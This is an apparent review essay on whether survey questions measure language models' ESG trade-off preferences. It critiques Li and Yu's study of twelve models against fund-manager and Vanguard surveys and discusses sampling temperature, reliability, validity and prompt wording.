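# Validity of Survey-Style Elicitation of Language Models' Value Trade-offs

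## What is being measured when a language model is asked to trade returns against social goals?

Researchers now give large language models, which are programs that continue text, questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. In finance, many of the questions concern ESG, a company's environmental, social and governance record. For example, Edmans and colleagues asked equity fund managers how much long-term, risk-adjusted shareholder return they would tolerate "a company sacrificing to improve its ES performance" (ES leaves out governance). Respondents choose one of five answers: no sacrifice at all, 1 to 10 basis points a year, 11 to 50, more than 50, or that no sacrifice is necessary because there is no trade-off. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, put this question to models from five developers,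 released in 2025 or earlier, and interpreted the answers as the models' own beliefs and preferences.

An elicitation is a procedure that gets a respondent to express a preference or belief. Finance researchers use elicitations because models now help to write investment research. Li and Yu also link analysts' adoption of AI tools to more favourable recommendations for high-ESG firms. Elicitations also matter to firms choosing a model. Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses large language models to screen every company it invests in, according to Chief Investment Officer's *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management*. The fund has stakes in around 7,200 companies and looks for risks such as forced labour and corruption, as Reuters reported in *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks* (2026). A bias in the model could change which companies a person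 examines. Evaluators use elicitations too. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) profiles how models handle risk, so that users can pick a model for a given job.

### From prompt to answer

In Li and Yu's set-up the model first receives a role prompt, here an instruction to answer as an active equity portfolio manager between November 2023 and February 2024. The question and its options follow. The software cuts all of this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

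$$P(i \mid x, \tau) = \frac{\exp(u_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j(x)/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $u_i(x)$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The software then draws one token with those probabilities. Suppose the letter B stands for 1 to 10 basis points and C for 11 to 50, B's score is higher by 1, and every other token has a negligible chance. With the same scores, the model picks B about 73% of the time at temperature 1, about 88% at 0.5, and almost always near 0. Li and Yu set the temperature to 0 for OpenAI's models and chose similar settings for the other models, so some of the uniformity across their 100 draws per question comes from the setting.

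Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this formula is mathematically identical to the random utility model, which economists use to describe human choice. In that model, a chooser takes the option whose utility, plus a random shock, is highest. Here, the language model's scores take the place of utility. The equivalence holds for any scores, including scores that depend on which letter labels an option, so it doesn't by itself show that a model has preferences about the options' content. Buchanan and Foster tested for such preferences separately, using menus of portfolios. The twelve models they tested mostly ranked portfolios consistently and favored those that clearly dominated others. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third asset worse than both others, could change the strength of a model's preference.

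Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. The final letter then depends on the reasoning as well as the prompt, so the probability of B is the combined probability of every line of reasoning that ends in B.

Pretraining on a very large body of text first shapes the scores, and post-training, which makes the model follow instructions and behave as its developer intends, then adjusts them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked that adjustment in small open models by posing 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics at successive points in training and classifying each response as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, caused most of the change, and the effect depended on the examples. On immigration, the probability of a neutral stance in one Llama model rose by 38 percentage points after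 training on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, and by 1 point after training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions. Alpaca's compilers meant it to teach instruction-following, so a model can pick up a lean from data chosen for another purpose. Preference optimisation, a later stage that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, usually changed stances less. Climate change, the topic nearest to ESG, was a partial exception, with support rising by between 1 and 27 points depending on the algorithm.

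### What a trade-off rate is

A trade-off rate is the amount of one good that someone would give up per unit of another, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. Suppose an investor with $10 million accepts a return that is 10 basis points (0.1%) lower each year. This costs $10,000 in the first year and about $183,000 over ten years if the money grows at 6.9% a year instead of 7%. The trade-off rate is the cost divided by what it buys. If the sacrifice cuts carbon dioxide emissions by 1,000 tonnes in the first year, the investor pays $10 a tonne, compared with $100 a tonne if it cuts them by only 100 tonnes.

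A trade-off rate is the return given up per unit of improvement in ES performance, but the survey question doesn't specify the size of the improvement. Better ES performance might mean fewer accidents in one warehouse or the end of coal burning across a whole group. Two respondents with the same trade-off rate can therefore choose different answers because they imagined different improvements. The answer bands are also wide, with the top of the 1-to-10 band ten times the bottom. The question is closer to measuring willingness to pay, the largest amount a respondent would give up, for an improvement that each respondent has to imagine.

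### Disposition, simulation or conduct

A model's answer of "1 to 10 basis points" might be evidence of its default disposition, of its simulation of a human investor, or of what it would do when advising a client or placing orders. These can differ within a single model, and each requires different evidence.

A model's default disposition is how it tends to settle the trade-off when nobody has told it how. To establish it, a researcher leaves the role out of the prompt and checks that the answer stays the same when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options. Li and Yu's main results come from prompts that assign the model a role. When they removed the role from GPT models' prompts, the answers became more favourable to ESG, so answers given in the role cannot be taken as the default.

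A simulation succeeds if it matches the people it imitates, so testing one requires human data. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a weighted sample of 2,907 Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life each would prefer. Income and length of life varied at random, so the choices implied a trade-off rate between the two. Nobody had yet published the human results, so the model could not simply have recalled them. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and its valuation of longevity came within 50% of the human one. These results do not show what GPT-5.4 would favour by default.

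Li and Yu tell the model to be a portfolio manager, find that its answers differ from those of real portfolio managers, and attribute the difference to beliefs embedded in the model. A poor imitation of a portfolio manager would produce the same difference, so comparing the model's answers with human answers cannot show which explanation is correct.

The evidence about a model's conduct is the funds it recommends, the scores it gives companies and the orders it places, under the instructions it would have in use. Its choices may also depend on whose money is at stake. Mikaelson and colleagues gave nine models a choice between a gamble worth 10 tokens on average and a sure amount, and estimated the sure amount at which each model switched. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens when it played for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched at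 9.50 in all three cases. If answers to ESG questions vary in the same way, the trade-offs Claude Opus 5 would accept for itself are a weak guide to its advice, while for GPT-5.6 Sol the distinction may not matter.

### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer when asked directly, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices in concrete situations imply. A model that picks "11 to 50 basis points" has stated a preference. Suppose the same model then has to choose a client's fund, and one option has an expected return of 7% while the other has 6.8% and a better ES record. If the model picks the 7% fund every time, its choices imply that it won't give up 20 basis points for the better record, even though that amount falls within its stated range.

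Researchers disagree about what counts as a revealed preference. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, use the term for decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a hypothetical choice has no consequences for the model. In their own experiments, a model had to carry out the task it picked. This stricter standard is hard to apply to investing. An experimenter can make a model do a tedious task, but the model has no savings, so a loss of 20 basis points falls on the client under any experimental design.

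### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes irrelevant details. A researcher can test the reliability of the investor question by asking it again in a fresh session and by reversing the order of the five options. A model can be much more consistent on one check than on the other. In Mikaelson and colleagues' stability tests, Opus 5's switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeats, but showing the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved it by 1.46 tokens.

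Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. The investor question can fall short of this. A model that picks the fifth answer, "no sacrifice is necessary," has expressed a belief about how companies work, and its willingness to pay remains unknown. One test of construct validity is whether different instruments agree. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied this test by having eight models judge outcomes such as shutdown and memory loss in five prompt formats. Among the five models that gave enough usable answers for the main analysis, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the format, and only 12.4% would remain if the format changed. The study came out of a short research sprint and its outcomes are far from finance, but a survey with one format cannot detect whether its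 results depend on that format.

Predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts behaviour outside the test. If the investor question has predictive validity, models that choose "11 to 50" should recommend lower-return funds with good ES records more often than models that choose zero.

A measurement can be highly reliable without being valid. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey on water quality and had each advise a household on whether to vote for an improvement that would raise its taxes. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round of voting, even at $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. Because price made no difference, nobody can infer from these votes how much the improvement is worth. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked for the maximum tax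 a household on $100,000 should accept, and Haiku's median answers ranged from only $575 to $1,650. The votes may have measured a habit of saying yes, but Alexander and Kling had not yet tested this by swapping the order of Yes and No.

Questionnaires that state the same attitude in opposite ways reveal a similar habit, because a consistent respondent who agrees with one version should disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that response bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the variance in human answers and 81% to 90% in language models' answers. The investor question has no reversed version, but one could ask how much ES performance the model would sacrifice for ten more basis points of return. If a model readily gives up each for the other, its answers show agreeableness rather than a trade-off rate.

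A model's answers can also be stable because it calculates them. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that recent models are more stable on gambles because they compute the expected value, which is the same however the gamble is worded. The investor question has no expected value to compute, so a model that is stable on gambles may not be stable on this question.

### Preferences or patterns in text

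Whether language models have preferences to measure is disputed. Wang and colleagues define preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain things over others, and take no position on whether models experience anything. By that definition, they find many preferences across 20 models. More capable models were more coherent when choosing which questions to answer, in that they less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Models also tended to avoid tedious work even though developers train them to be helpful, which makes it harder to explain all their choices as behavior that training rewarded.

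The opposing view is that models reproduce regularities in text. Abdel Haq and colleagues trace its best-known form, the "stochastic parrots" argument, to a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) makes a milder claim, attributing the preferences to the generated text rather than to the model. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) likewise treats survey answers as distributions of output under controlled conditions. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, borrows two descriptions of a model from earlier work, as an ensemble of many agents and as a compressed library. Under either description, one sampled conversation resembles one respondent, and a trade-off rate attributed to the model would be an average across respondents that might not match the rate of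 any one of them.

The life-story experiment does not fully support either side. A model that recovers an unpublished trade-off rate has learned more than stock phrases, but this is knowledge of what people value. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which compares models' statements with their behaviour, acknowledges that its results are not strong evidence of preferences in any more demanding sense, such as one that requires consciousness.

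Someone choosing a model to screen companies needs to know whether a lean towards ES performance persists when the wording changes and when the model is doing actual screening. Repeating one survey question cannot establish this, however many times it is asked. A stable lean would affect the screening whether it is a preference or a pattern learned from text, so the person choosing the model does not have to decide which it is.

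## How do models answer investors' survey questions, and do the answers show a preference?

Li and Yu took their questions from two surveys of investors, one of professional fund managers and one of people with savings at the asset manager Vanguard. Many of the fund managers also commented on their answers. These comments help in interpreting the models' results, because some answer options measure something other than a preference.

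### The two surveys of people

Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2025) surveyed 509 managers of active equity funds, which pick shares instead of following an index, for *Sustainable Investing in Practice* between November 2023 and February 2024. They took names from Morningstar, a fund data company, guessed the email addresses, and estimated the response rate at 8% to 12%. Of the managers, 219 ran funds with a sustainability label and 290 ran funds without one, which Edmans and colleagues call traditional. A revised version (Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, 2026) has the same sample and the same main result, that only 27% of managers would tolerate any loss of return for better environmental and social (ES) performance.

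Before the main questions, the managers read a definition of ES performance as a company's actual effects on the environment and society. The definition excluded efforts to look good in ratings and the environment's effects on the company, such as flood damage to a factory.

Li and Yu reused four parts of this survey. In those parts, managers ranked six drivers of a company's long-term value, including ES performance. They rated how material eight ES issues were, meaning how much each affected their assessment of a company's value. They also predicted whether companies with good and bad ES performance would outperform or underperform, and answered the trade-off question.

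In *Four facts about ESG beliefs and investor portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2025) studied Vanguard's US clients. Vanguard has surveyed a random sample of them every two months since 2017, and about 2,000 people reply each time, many of them in more than one round. Giglio and colleagues analysed the sixteen rounds between June 2021 and December 2023 that included ESG questions (Li and Yu report six). The respondents were 63 years old on average and had about $684,000 at Vanguard, so they were older and richer than most American investors.

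On average, the clients expected the US stock market to return 7.13% a year over the next ten years and a diversified ESG portfolio to return 5.20%. They also picked the most important reason to invest in ESG. Of the clients, 48% saw no specific reason, 24% said it was the right thing to do, 22% thought ESG portfolios would hold their value if climate risks materialised, and 6% expected them to beat the market. Finally, the clients said how concerned they were about climate change.

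Vanguard also knows what its clients own, so Giglio and colleagues could compare the answers with real portfolios. Clients who saw no reason to invest in ESG held almost no ESG funds. But an ethical motive alone was a poor guide to what a client would give up. Among clients who gave the ethical reason, 11% of those who expected ESG investments to beat the market by more than half a percentage point a year owned an ESG fund, compared with only 4% of those who expected them to trail by more than that.

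### How Li and Yu put the questions to models

Li and Yu used the fund-manager role only for the questions from the fund-manager survey. For the Vanguard questions, the model had to answer as a US retail investor between June 2021 and December 2023. Li and Yu then averaged each model's 100 answers to each question.

The paper's text mostly refers to ten models, but its tables contain twelve, and the published averages cover all twelve. Five come from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo), three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Haiku) and two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The others are DeepSeek V3.1, from China, and Mistral Large, from France. Newer models have superseded all of them.

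The role prompts that Li and Yu print leave out some information that the human respondents had. They don't specify whether the fund has a sustainability label, which affects managers' answers, and they don't define ES performance. The managers had instructions to exclude a company's exposure to climate risk from ES performance. A model that included it would have good reason to call ES performance financially important. This might explain part of the difference on greenhouse gas emissions, whose materiality the models rated 3.41 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.50 for the managers.

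### The trade-off question

The trade-off question is about total shareholder return, which is the gain in the share price plus dividends. Its five options received these shares of the answers:

| | Zero: would not tolerate any sacrifice | 1–10 basis points a year | 11–50 basis points a year | More than 50 basis points a year | No sacrifice is necessary since there is no trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
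| All fund managers | 33% | 14% | 9% | 3% | 40% |
| Traditional funds | 41% | 12% | 9% | 2% | 35% |
| Sustainable funds | 22% | 16% | 10% | 5% | 47% |
| Average of twelve models | 0% | 47% | 17% | 0% | 35% |

Li and Yu conclude that models are more willing than people to give up returns, and that values drive this willingness. They also describe the models as presenting a unified stance. But no model's answers resembled the average across models. GPT-5 chose 1 to 10 basis points in 99 of its 100 runs, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large each did so in at least 97. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose 11 to 50 basis points. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash always answered that there was no trade-off, as did DeepSeek V3.1 in 90 runs. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied much between runs, choosing "no trade-off" about two-thirds of the time and 1 to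 10 basis points otherwise.

The models' apparent preference for larger sacrifices therefore comes almost entirely from Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other ten models accepted more than 10 basis points in only 7 of their 1,000 answers, whereas 12% of the fund managers did. Most models differ from people more narrowly, in that they never chose zero and many chose the smallest sacrifice on offer.

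A third of the managers chose zero. Many cited fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in their clients' interests, which suggests that their answers often did not reflect their personal preferences. An earlier version of the question asked how much return the managers themselves would sacrifice. Every tester answered zero because of this duty, so Edmans and colleagues changed the question to ask what a manager would tolerate a company doing. Even with the new wording, 54% of managers of traditional US funds chose zero. A manager who cares a great deal about pollution might give this answer at work and still pay extra for a green fund with their own savings.

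The difference between 33% and 0% could therefore reflect how seriously managers and models take the duty to clients rather than how much they value ES performance. The models may have ignored the duty, or they may have treated a few basis points as too little to violate it. One manager of a sustainable fund called even 50 basis points a rounding error, given how much share prices move in a day. The models' choices alone can't settle this, and Li and Yu report no explanations from the models.

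Managers who accepted a sacrifice were not always expressing a preference for ES performance over returns either. Of the 24 comments on these answers, seven described accepting a loss only in the short term, although the question was about long-term returns. Another three attributed the sacrifice to the fund's mandate, and only five clearly expressed a willingness to give up long-term returns. Edmans and colleagues conclude that the true share of managers who would make the trade is almost certainly below 27%.

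### A belief among the preferences

The fifth option creates a separate problem because it states a belief that better ES performance costs shareholders nothing. Someone who believes this might accept a large loss if one turned out to be necessary, or might refuse to lose a single basis point.

The managers' comments suggest that many would refuse to sacrifice returns. One manager of a sustainable fund wrote that the right environmental and social investments should raise returns, and ruled out any sacrifice for "puff projects". Others limited the claim of no trade-off to particular investments, or to a reasonable level of spending. Edmans and colleagues infer that most managers who chose the no-trade-off option would not tolerate a company sacrificing returns.

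Excluding the fifth option is one way to separate belief from preference, because it leaves only respondents who accept that there is a trade-off. Of every 100 managers, 59 remain, and 26 of those (44%) would tolerate a sacrifice. (The 26 differs from the 27% given for all managers only because of rounding.) The share is 36% among managers of traditional funds, 58% among managers of sustainable funds and 100% among the models. The gap between models and managers is wider by this measure than in the full table.

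However, this calculation assumes that the respondents it leaves out are like the rest. If everyone who chose the fifth option would refuse a sacrifice when one was necessary, 27% of managers and 65% of the models' answers would favour a sacrifice. If they would all accept one, the figures would be 67% and 100%. The ranges for managers and models therefore barely overlap. The difference would disappear only if nearly all the managers who chose the fifth option would accept a sacrifice and the models that chose it would refuse, but the managers' comments suggest otherwise.

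Taken together, the models' answers show a greater stated willingness to give up some return. But "no trade-off" was the most common answer for five of the twelve models, and GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash never chose a sacrifice, so there is no evidence that they are willing to make one. Li and Yu write that nearly all models accept at least a small sacrifice, but this is true only of the other ten.

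The fifth option also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-4 Turbo gave the eight ES issues an average materiality of 3.62, expected companies with good ES performance to outperform strongly, and always answered that there was no trade-off. GPT-5 gave the issues an average of 2.29, expected moderate outperformance, and almost always accepted a loss of 1 to 10 basis points. GPT-5 therefore looks more willing to give up returns for ES performance on the trade-off question, even though GPT-4 Turbo rated ES performance more favourably everywhere else in the fund-manager survey.

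A model that stops believing that ES improvements are free has to pick one of the other four options. If it picks 1 to 10 basis points, it appears to have gained a preference, even though only its belief may have changed. Anyone comparing an old model with its successor on this question could therefore get the direction of change wrong.

A researcher would do better to ask two questions instead of one. The first would be whether improving ES performance usually costs shareholders anything. For the second, the researcher would tell the respondent that a particular improvement will cost 20 basis points a year and ask whether the company should go ahead. GPT-4 Turbo could then no longer avoid the choice by answering that there is no trade-off.

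### Do a model's answers fit together?

If the answers come from a stable set of beliefs and preferences, they should be consistent with one another. The table below shows each model's results. A lower rank means that ES performance was ranked as more important to a company's value, and the last column shows the expected annual return of an ESG portfolio minus that of the market. The human results in the first four columns come from fund managers, and those in the last column come from Vanguard's clients.

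| | Rank of ES performance (1 to 6) | Average materiality (0 to 4) | Good ES performers (−2 to +2) | Most common trade-off answer | ESG portfolio minus market (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.01 | 2.29 | +0.57 | No trade-off | −1.93 |
| GPT-5 | 5.23 | 2.29 | +1.00 | 1–10 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.00 | 2.10 | +1.00 | No trade-off | −0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 4.04 | 2.63 | +1.00 | 1–10 | 0.00 |
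| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.30 | 3.62 | +2.00 | No trade-off | +0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.08 | 3.12 | +1.33 | No trade-off | No figure given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.00 | 2.38 | +1.00 | 1–10 | −0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.99 | 2.48 | +1.00 | 1–10 | −0.50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.00 | 3.38 | +1.00 | 11–50 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.62 | 3.52 | +2.00 | No trade-off | +0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.00 | 2.81 | +1.00 | 11–50 | −0.75 |
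| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.96 | 3.08 | +1.00 | No trade-off | −0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 4.38 | 2.71 | +0.93 | 1–10 | −0.35 |

Li and Yu's results contradict the claim in their introduction that every major model gives ES performance substantially more importance than fund managers do. GPT-5 ranked it lower than the managers did, and Claude Sonnet 4 put it last in every run. GPT-4.1, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.1 were within 0.05 of the managers' average. The mean rank across all twelve models, 4.63, falls between the fund managers' average and that of managers of sustainable funds, who ranked ES performance higher, at 4.49.

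Ranking also exaggerates the tilt. The six ranks always add up to 21, so when one item falls, others must rise. The models ranked capital structure (how a company divides its financing between debt and shares) at 5.84 on average, far below the managers' 4.13. That alone lifts the other five items by a combined 1.71 places. ES performance gained 0.38 of a place and governance gained 0.77. The models could have produced these numbers by ranking capital structure low, without particularly favoring ES performance.

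The materiality ratings don't have this problem, because a respondent can rate every issue highly. Most models' average ratings are higher than the managers', but GPT-4.1's is lower. GPT-5's average equals the managers', although it rated five of the eight issues lower than they did. Li and Yu notice in the rankings that newer models tend to favour ES performance less. The materiality ratings show broadly the same trend for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's newer model rated the issues as much more material than its older one did (3.52 compared with 2.81).

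All twelve models expected companies with good ES performance to outperform. Yet of the eleven models that gave figures, seven expected an ESG portfolio to trail the market, GPT-4o expected the two to match, and only GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash expected the ESG portfolio to do better. GPT-5, for example, forecast 6.45% a year for the ESG portfolio and 6.84% for the market. On average, the models expected the ESG portfolio to lag, as the clients did, but by a smaller margin. Li and Yu write at one point that models reverse the clients' view, which is true only of the three models that expected the ESG portfolio to do better.

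GPT-5's two answers may not contradict each other, though they appear to. It answered once as a fund manager and once as a retail investor, with a different date for each role. The fund-manager question is about the risk-adjusted returns of companies whose actual ES performance is good, while the retail question is about the unadjusted returns of a portfolio with an ESG label. Such a portfolio can hold companies that are good at filling in questionnaires, or ones that have become too expensive. The people in the two surveys differed in the same direction, with managers leaning towards outperformance and Vanguard's clients expecting ESG to lag. To find out whether GPT-5 contradicts itself, a researcher would have to keep the role fixed and ask about the same companies in both questions.

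Some models' answers are consistent across questions. Only GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted that good ES performers would strongly outperform and bad ones would strongly underperform. They also gave the highest materiality ratings and never reported a trade-off. A respondent who believed that good ES performance raises returns would answer the same way. These answers are therefore evidence of optimism about returns, but they don't show whether the models would sacrifice anything for ES performance.

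Claude Sonnet 4 comes closer to showing a preference that goes beyond financial return. It ranked ES performance last among the six drivers of value but would still tolerate a small loss to improve it. It also expected good ES performers to outperform, which is compatible with accepting a loss if good ES performance accompanies high returns without causing them. Of the managers who expected outperformance, 95% agreed that good ES performance goes along with other strengths that raise returns. For example, a well-run company may have both good ES performance and high returns, but spending more on ES performance does not improve a badly run company.

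The models' answers about motives only partly support the idea that values drive the models. Seven models mostly said the best reason to invest in ESG was that it is the right thing to do. The other five mostly chose protection against climate risk, which is a financial reason. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the two models that accepted the largest sacrifices, gave the financial reason every time, though it was then answering as a retail investor. On average, 61% of the models' answers gave the ethical reason, compared with 24% of the clients'. Much of that difference arises because some clients said they had no specific reason, which no model ever did. Among clients who gave a reason, 46% gave the ethical one.

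Giglio and colleagues warn that respondents sometimes hesitate to say they have no reason, and that some clients may have picked climate protection instead. The models avoided both answers that amount to a refusal, zero sacrifice and "no specific reason". If models are even less likely than people to say they have no reason when that is true, their answers would look more principled than they are.

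All the models agreed on only one question, which asked about climate concern. Every model answered "very concerned" or "extremely concerned", while 49% of the clients gave one of those answers. This is weak evidence about investing, since a quarter of the highly concerned clients still saw no specific reason to invest in ESG, perhaps because they doubted that it would help.

Li and Yu also stress how little the models' return forecasts vary. They report standard deviations of 0.87 percentage points for the market and 0.71 for the ESG portfolio, compared with 3.96 and 4.88 for the clients' forecasts. The averages for individual models imply roughly 0.7 for the market and 0.9 for ESG, so Li and Yu seem to have swapped the two labels. A bigger flaw is that they compare the averages of eleven models with about 30,000 individual human answers, and averages vary much less than individual answers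 do. When Giglio and colleagues averaged the clients' forecasts by age group, the expected gap between ESG and the market differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between groups. Across the models, that gap ranges from −0.75 to +0.50. Whether models are more uniform than people therefore depends on whether one model should count as one person or as a whole group.

### Other questionnaires and newer models

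A second study found large differences between developers. Bush, Aksoy and colleagues (2025), in *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, gave five models questionnaires about sustainability and AI, 100 times each. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. One questionnaire used two scales from 1 to 6 to measure agreement that AI and sustainability support each other and agreement that they conflict. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 on mutual support and Llama averaged 5.52. GPT-4o was also the only model that rated conflict above support. People in an earlier study averaged 4.26 for support and 4.03 for conflict, so they tended to agree with both. Li and Yu found the ESG tilt stable across developers, but the developer clearly can matter when the subject is sustainability more broadly.

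Bush and colleagues also asked how AI would affect each of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending hunger to clean energy. GPT-4o's average rating of 4.77 out of 6 was the second highest of the five models, and it gave clean energy 5.88. A company that saw only these ratings would think GPT-4o enthusiastic about AI's contribution to sustainability, although its answers to the other questionnaire suggest scepticism. The two questionnaires ask about different things, since AI could help with most of the goals and still compete with sustainability for money and electricity. But a general label such as "sceptical" doesn't fit GPT-4o's answers to both.

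The prompts told the models not to write any negative sentences on the subject and banned words such as "cannot" and "however", which may have raised some of the scores. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scales had low reliability. On a scale from 1 (favours AI) to 6 (favours sustainability), Llama (3.41) and Mistral (3.37) scored slightly below the midpoint of 3.5, although the paper reports that all five models considered sustainability more important than AI. None of the questions asked the models to give up a return, so the study is evidence about their attitudes to sustainability but not about trade-offs.

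The largest recent comparison, *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026), covers 31 models. Kunkel and colleagues used 17 questions from a regular survey of environmental awareness in Germany, which had 2,552 respondents in 2024. Seven questions measure emotional concern about the environment, and ten measure how people think about it. In the main test, Kunkel and colleagues didn't assign the models a role. They also checked whether the order of the options affected the models' answers and excluded three models for which it did. Li and Yu don't report such a check.

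Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both measures, and four scored below it on both. But 22 models were within one standard deviation of the average, which includes about 68% of Germans. So most models lean green, but most are also within the range of ordinary opinion. This result is milder than Li and Yu's, and it is about general attitudes, which people can hold without wanting to pay for them.

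Kunkel and colleagues also asked two questions about money, which separate belief from preference better than the investor question does. They asked how much economic damage a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, and then how much emitting a tonne should cost. Most models gave values between 50 and 200 euros. The German Environment Agency estimates the damage at 300 euros, and permits in the European Union's carbon market sold for an average of about 73 euros in 2025. Most models set the price at or below their own estimate of the damage. If a model puts the damage at 150 euros and the price at 100, for example, the price reflects something besides the damage, such as the burden on households. From the price alone, a researcher couldn't tell whether it reflected a low estimate of the damage or a trade-off against other things.

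These are still prices for society to set, and nobody in the question loses any investment return. No published study appears to have repeated Li and Yu's investor questions on models released in 2026. Their results cover GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and older models. Each developer's models answered differently from one another, so it is risky to assume that a successor would answer the same way.

A repeat would also need up-to-date answers from people. Between June 2021 and December 2023, the share of Vanguard's clients who saw no good reason to invest in ESG rose by 5 percentage points, and the amount by which clients expected ESG investments to trail the market grew from 1 to 2.5 percentage points a year. In the fall of 2025, the Stanford Graduate School of Business and a group at the Hoover Institution surveyed 2,653 American investors and found that concern about environmental issues had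 fallen in every age group. Part of any difference between a new model's answers and the old surveys could therefore come from changes in people's opinions.

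## How much do question wording and an assigned role change the answer?

Li and Yu put each investor question to the models in a single wording. Another wording might have produced different answers, but whether that would be a problem depends on what the new wording changed. A synonym, a spelling mistake or an unrelated earlier question should not affect the answer, and if it does, the measurement is unreliable. New information can justify a different answer. For example, a fund manager who learns that the money belongs to pensioners, or that the law requires putting their returns first, may have good reason to sacrifice less of the return. A model whose answers stayed the same regardless of such facts would be a poor adviser.

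The line between the two kinds of change isn't always clear. In their trade-off question, Li and Yu ask about "sacrificing" returns. Replacing this word with "investing" would imply that the company will get something back, and a respondent could reasonably accept a larger amount. A rewording also has to fit the answer options. "How important is ES performance compared with returns?" sounds close to the original, but nobody can answer it in basis points. It is therefore worth having people check that two versions mean the same thing before counting a model's different answers against it.

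### Rewording the prompt

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answers to 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, depend on the text around the question. The questions stayed the same across three prompts. The first prompt contained an instruction, the question and the options. The second also supplied the start of the model's reply, in which it agreed to select an option. The third added a solved question about which animal lives in water, a topic unrelated to values. Shen and colleagues then counted how often a model's most probable answer changed between each pair of prompts.

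The researchers tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Answers changed often enough that the researchers advised caution about mid-sized models, even when answers are averaged over several prompts. Larger models were more consistent. Some of the instability came from how the researchers read the answers. A model's software treats the letter A and the letter A with a space before it as different tokens, and for some models, counting one instead of the other changed more than half of the answers. A researcher could mistake this effect for a change in the model's values.

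Earlier work on older models also found instability. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, changed survey questions in three ways that should not affect the answers. All nine models' answers shifted by statistically significant amounts, unlike people's. *The Generation Gap* (2024) used eight prompts for each of 249 World Values Survey questions and got inconsistent answers to 56.3% of the questions. Most of these changes were small, since for 95.5% of the questions more than half of the responses fell on one option or its neighbours. Small changes matter more on the investor question, where the option next to 1 to 10 basis points is 11 to 50, and the scale has no option for saying that there is no trade-off.

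Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared different kinds of rewording. They cite work by Röttger and colleagues from 2024 as earlier evidence that paraphrases and forced choices can change a model's survey answers. Their own experiment covered four families of open models (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) at temperature 0, so that random sampling could not explain the changes. For each question they calculated a consistency score:

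$$C = \frac{\max_y n(y)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of versions of the prompt and $n(y)$ is the number of versions that received answer $y$. If four out of five versions receive the same answer, the score is 0.8.

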